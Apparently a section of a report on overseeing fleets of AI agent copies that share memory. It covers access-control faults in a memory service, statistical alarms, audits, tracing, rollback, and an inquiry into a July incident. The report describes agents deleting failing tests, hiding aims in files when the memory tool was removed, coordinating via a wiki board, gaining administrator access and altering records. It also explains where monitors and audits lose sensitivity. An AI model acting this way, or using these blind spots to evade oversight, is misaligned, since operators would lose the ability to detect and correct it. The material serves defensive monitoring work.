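These labels are useful only if the software obeys them. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked this on MemClaw, a commercial memory service, in a study published in June. They divide the problem into four dimensions: scope (who may read a note), time (which version is current), provenance, and propagation (how notes move between agents). Their rule for scope is

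$$w \in r \;\Rightarrow\; \text{auth}(a, s, G)$$

If note $w$ appears in the results $r$ that agent $a$ receives, the governing rules $G$ must allow $a$ to read notes with scope $s$. The researchers wrote a program that sent requests to the live service and checked the responses against the rules. In their experiments, a "fleet" is a group of agents under one customer's account.

| Dimension | Probe | Result |
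|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Trace 50 chains of four notes back to the start | All 50 complete, with the right writers |
| Propagation | Search for 40 new notes | The writer's fleet found them in 117 of 120 searches, other fleets in none of 80 |
| Time | Write 200 pairs of contradictory notes | Correct in all 90 pairs where the store accepted both notes |
| Scope | Search for notes outside the searcher's scope | 72 of 164 searches returned them |

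The researchers found another scope fault when an agent requested a note directly by its identifier. The agent's trust level barred it from reading other fleets' notes, but the service returned one anyway. The software had identified the agent correctly but did not use the result. The researchers had at first suspected a limit of the login system, and could rule this out only by sending a request to the running service. The operator fixed the fault the next day, and the service refused all 36 such requests in a repeat test.

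The fault in the time dimension came from the interaction of two reasonable features. A filter first rejected notes that nearly duplicated an existing note, and a second feature then marked an old note as outdated when a new one contradicted it. A correction can be nearly identical to the note it corrects, as with "the service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B", so the filter could reject it before the second feature checked it. The filter rejected 206 of 400 notes, although some of them were near-copies only because the test's wording lacked variety.

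Careful bookkeeping also slows down writes. In the contradiction test, the median write took 1.8 seconds, and the slowest 1% took more than 19 seconds, but other agents could find a note as soon as the write finished.

Margalit and colleagues tested their own product in one customer's account and did not compare it with a competing product. They report its faults prominently and have published the test program and its records, so others can repeat the work. The study covers only the store. Even a store that follows every rule will deliver a harmful note to a copy allowed to read it.

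### An alarm for the whole fleet

Suppose a monitor counts sessions in which a copy deletes a failing test. In a normal week, a fleet has 100 such events in 100,000 sessions, but this week it has 150. If the sessions are independent, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the count is five standard deviations above normal. Chance alone would produce that less than once in 100,000 weeks.

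Copies that share a store fail in clusters, so their weekly counts vary more. If sharing multiplies the variance by ten, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 31.6$, and

$$\frac{150 - 100}{31.6} \approx 1.6$$

A count that high would appear in about 6% of normal weeks, or three times a year. An operator who still wanted five standard deviations would have to wait for 258 events.

Very little correlation can cause this. In the formula for effective sample size, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (n-1)r$. With 100,000 sessions, the factor reaches ten when $r$ is only 0.00009, a correlation too small to notice by comparing pairs of sessions. An operator can estimate the factor by dividing the variance of past weekly counts by their mean, but the estimate is rough. If 20 weeks of counts give a factor of ten, the true value could plausibly be from 6 to 21. An undetected past outbreak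 would also raise the estimate and make the alarm less sensitive to the next one.

The operator should still investigate the 150 events, because a cluster caused by one note is what the operator wants to find. The operator can start by counting the events in each store. Suppose there are 100 stores, each with 1,000 sessions and one expected event. If 99 stores have 99 events between them and the last has 51, the operator knows which store to read. If every store has one or two, none stands out, and the cause is more likely to be something they all share, such as a new version of the model or a broken tool. Only the pooled count would reveal that kind of change.

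This alarm works only for events that somebody has thought to count. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool for finding others. The tool summarises each action that agents take, places similar actions near one another, and highlights those that are much more common in one group of agents than in another. The groups could be two stores, or this week and last week. A person must then decide whether a difference is harmful. Harmful behaviour that is equally common in both groups won't be highlighted.

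### Comparison copies and audits

To find out whether the store caused a change, an operator can rerun a small share of live requests without the store, as in the matched comparison described earlier. Users don't see the second result. If failures rise both with and without the store, the requests, the tools or the model have probably changed. The second run costs as much as the first and needs simulated or read-only tools so that it doesn't repeat actions such as sending a payment.

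These comparisons work best for common outcomes. If sessions are independent, detecting a fall in the success rate from 82% to 80% with 80% probability takes about 6,000 sessions in each group. Detecting a rise in a rare failure from 0.10% to 0.15% with the same probability takes about 78,000. For rare failures, rerunning only the sessions that the monitor flagged takes fewer runs. The operator should rerun them both with and without the store, because some would succeed the second time by chance.

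Audits are meant to catch problems before they show up in the counts. While the fleet is running, an audit can repeat the frozen-memory probes described earlier or examine the text of the memory entries. Das and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 screen each note before storage, which cut the success rate of inherited aims from 58% to 27%. Screening worked better on plainly harmful aims (48% to 14%) than on subtler ones (68% to 40%). Notes with subtler aims read like ordinary office policy, and the auditor saw only the text of the note.

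An audit also has to cover more than the official store. When Das and colleagues removed the memory tool, many copies saved the aim in ordinary files instead. Success fell from 71% to 11% on the combinations of model and scenario tested, mainly because later copies often didn't open those files.

When there are too many entries to read, the auditor can start with the ones that copies retrieve most often. If 1% of the entries account for half of all retrievals, reading that 1% covers half of the fleet's exposure.

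### Tracing and rollback

Every time the read path returns an entry, the software can log which entry and version it returned and which session received it. If an entry turns out to be bad, the operator can then list the sessions that read it, warn their users and examine what those sessions wrote. The log takes little storage, since a fleet with 50,000 sessions a day and five retrievals in each would add 250,000 short records daily. But it won't show when a copy finds the same text by opening a file, unless the operator logs file access too.

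The number of suspect entries can grow quickly. If 20 sessions read each entry and each session writes one new entry, one bad entry leads to 20 suspect entries, then 400, then 8,000. Most of these will be harmless, since many sessions read an entry without using it. The operator therefore has to check content as well, by searching for the false claim or rerunning a sample of sessions without the bad entry.

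*Rollback* means returning the store to an earlier version. It is quicker than tracing and doesn't depend on finding every bad entry, but it removes good entries too. The longer a problem goes unnoticed, the more entries a rollback removes. In the July incident, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. A fleet that writes 10,000 entries a day would lose 80,000 entries by rolling back eight days. An operator can restore the old version at once, set the later entries aside and readmit those that pass a check.

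Copies that are still running also have to restart, because they may have the bad entry in their contexts and could write it back into the clean store. A rollback can't recall an email that a copy has sent or restore records that it has deleted somewhere else.

It also has to be clear who may freeze or delete entries in a shared memory. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, systems governed by several organisations under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can clear its agents' shared memory alone. When agents from different companies share a memory, the companies have to agree in advance who can freeze or delete entries. Nobody has that power over notes that agents leave on the open web.

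### Investigating an incident

The inquiry into the July incident is the best evidence so far of how hard this work is. The agents' transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore used AI agents for most of the analysis, which cost about $400,000 in model usage.

The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third retold an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. An automated search for altered records found 96 affected transcripts but missed other cases that the investigators knew about. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person would have avoided most of these errors given enough time, but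 could not have covered the material in the time available.

The choice of transcripts also affected what the team found. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, it supplied 1,196 from agents that had used the message board. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, writes that the team learned about the altered records and the board's main coordinator only on that visit. Searching for signs of the final harm finds the sessions that took part in it, but the harm may have originated in sessions that only read or wrote the shared messages. An investigator with a retrieval log can select sessions by what they read.

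The records may be unreliable. By the time OpenAI collected the board's contents on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed much, but they can't rule it out. Logs are safer when they are stored where the copies can't write to them.

The benchmark MessageBoardAuditBench measures how well models can do such an investigation alone. It gives them the posts and site records from the German wiki that agents had used as a message board, then compares their reports with the report by the human researchers who discovered the board. Coverage of 38 findings makes up 70% of the score, and the quality of the summary makes up the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the best average with two hours, 51.5%, although an older model took over partway through all three of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% with two hours and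 29% with ten minutes.

Models lost points for leaving things out, which a 3,000-word limit forced them to do, so a score of 51.5% doesn't mean that half of the report was wrong. With a 5,000-word limit, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points, so part of its difficulty lay in choosing what to report. The benchmark also leaves out one of the hardest parts of the July inquiry, which was realising that the first set of records was incomplete and asking for more.

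Greenblatt expects investigations to get harder, because agents' ability to pursue large projects is growing faster than anyone's ability to understand them. The July agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, but future agents may not. Investigating a company's memory store should be easier in some respects, since the operator can decide beforehand what to log and where copies may write.

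### Privacy and pooled logs

Fleet-level evidence is most useful when it covers many customers, but their sessions contain medical records, unreleased code and private messages. A pool of full transcripts would be a shared store of secrets, and one customer's data could leak through the monitoring system.

An operator can do much of the monitoring without pooling any text. The alarm requires only the number of sessions and events for each store. Tracing requires identifiers for entries and sessions, but the text can stay with the customer. Even counts can identify people when a store has only a few users, so small stores may have to be combined. The main conflict with privacy arises when a count rises and somebody has to read the sessions to find out why. A contract can specify in advance who may read them and how soon those readers must delete any copies. If customers refuse this access,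 their sessions stay private, but the developer may be unable to tell that several of them have the same problem.

A model can also read logs so that people see only the few transcripts that need attention. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched stored transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This approach works well when one transcript contains all the evidence, but it would miss a change visible only across many transcripts.

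Transcripts that users publish are another source, and studying them requires no private logs. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected them as evidence of misconduct by deployed AI systems, and found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, had recorded only a small fraction of the cases. But people publish what they notice and find striking, so a plausible wrong answer that came from another user's note is unlikely to appear.

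### What the law and developers' policies require

The European Union's AI Act has rules for the period after a system's release. The text as amended in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, 2026) covers providers outside the Union that sell there. As adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems, which could include copies that share a store. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days.

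These duties do not apply to most of the fleets discussed here. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and safety components of certain products, but usually not ordinary coding or office assistants. A serious incident means something like a death, major property damage or a breach of fundamental rights, so a note that spoils 30 reports a day would not normally count. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, however the models are used.

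The rules also take effect at different times. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the monitoring and reporting duties apply from 2 August 2026 for AI in one group of regulated products. But the main requirements for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027, or August 2028 for those in regulated products, so for now providers have few requirements to check compliance against. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. That guidance would be a natural place to settle whether a shared store counts as part of the system a provider has to monitor.

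Mallen's review of five companies showed that developers' own safety documents cover little of this. Outside scrutiny also depends on the company's consent. OpenAI invited Wijk and colleagues in and gave them unusually broad access, but it also set the dates they could examine, agreed the seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded OpenAI's security measures and planned remedies.
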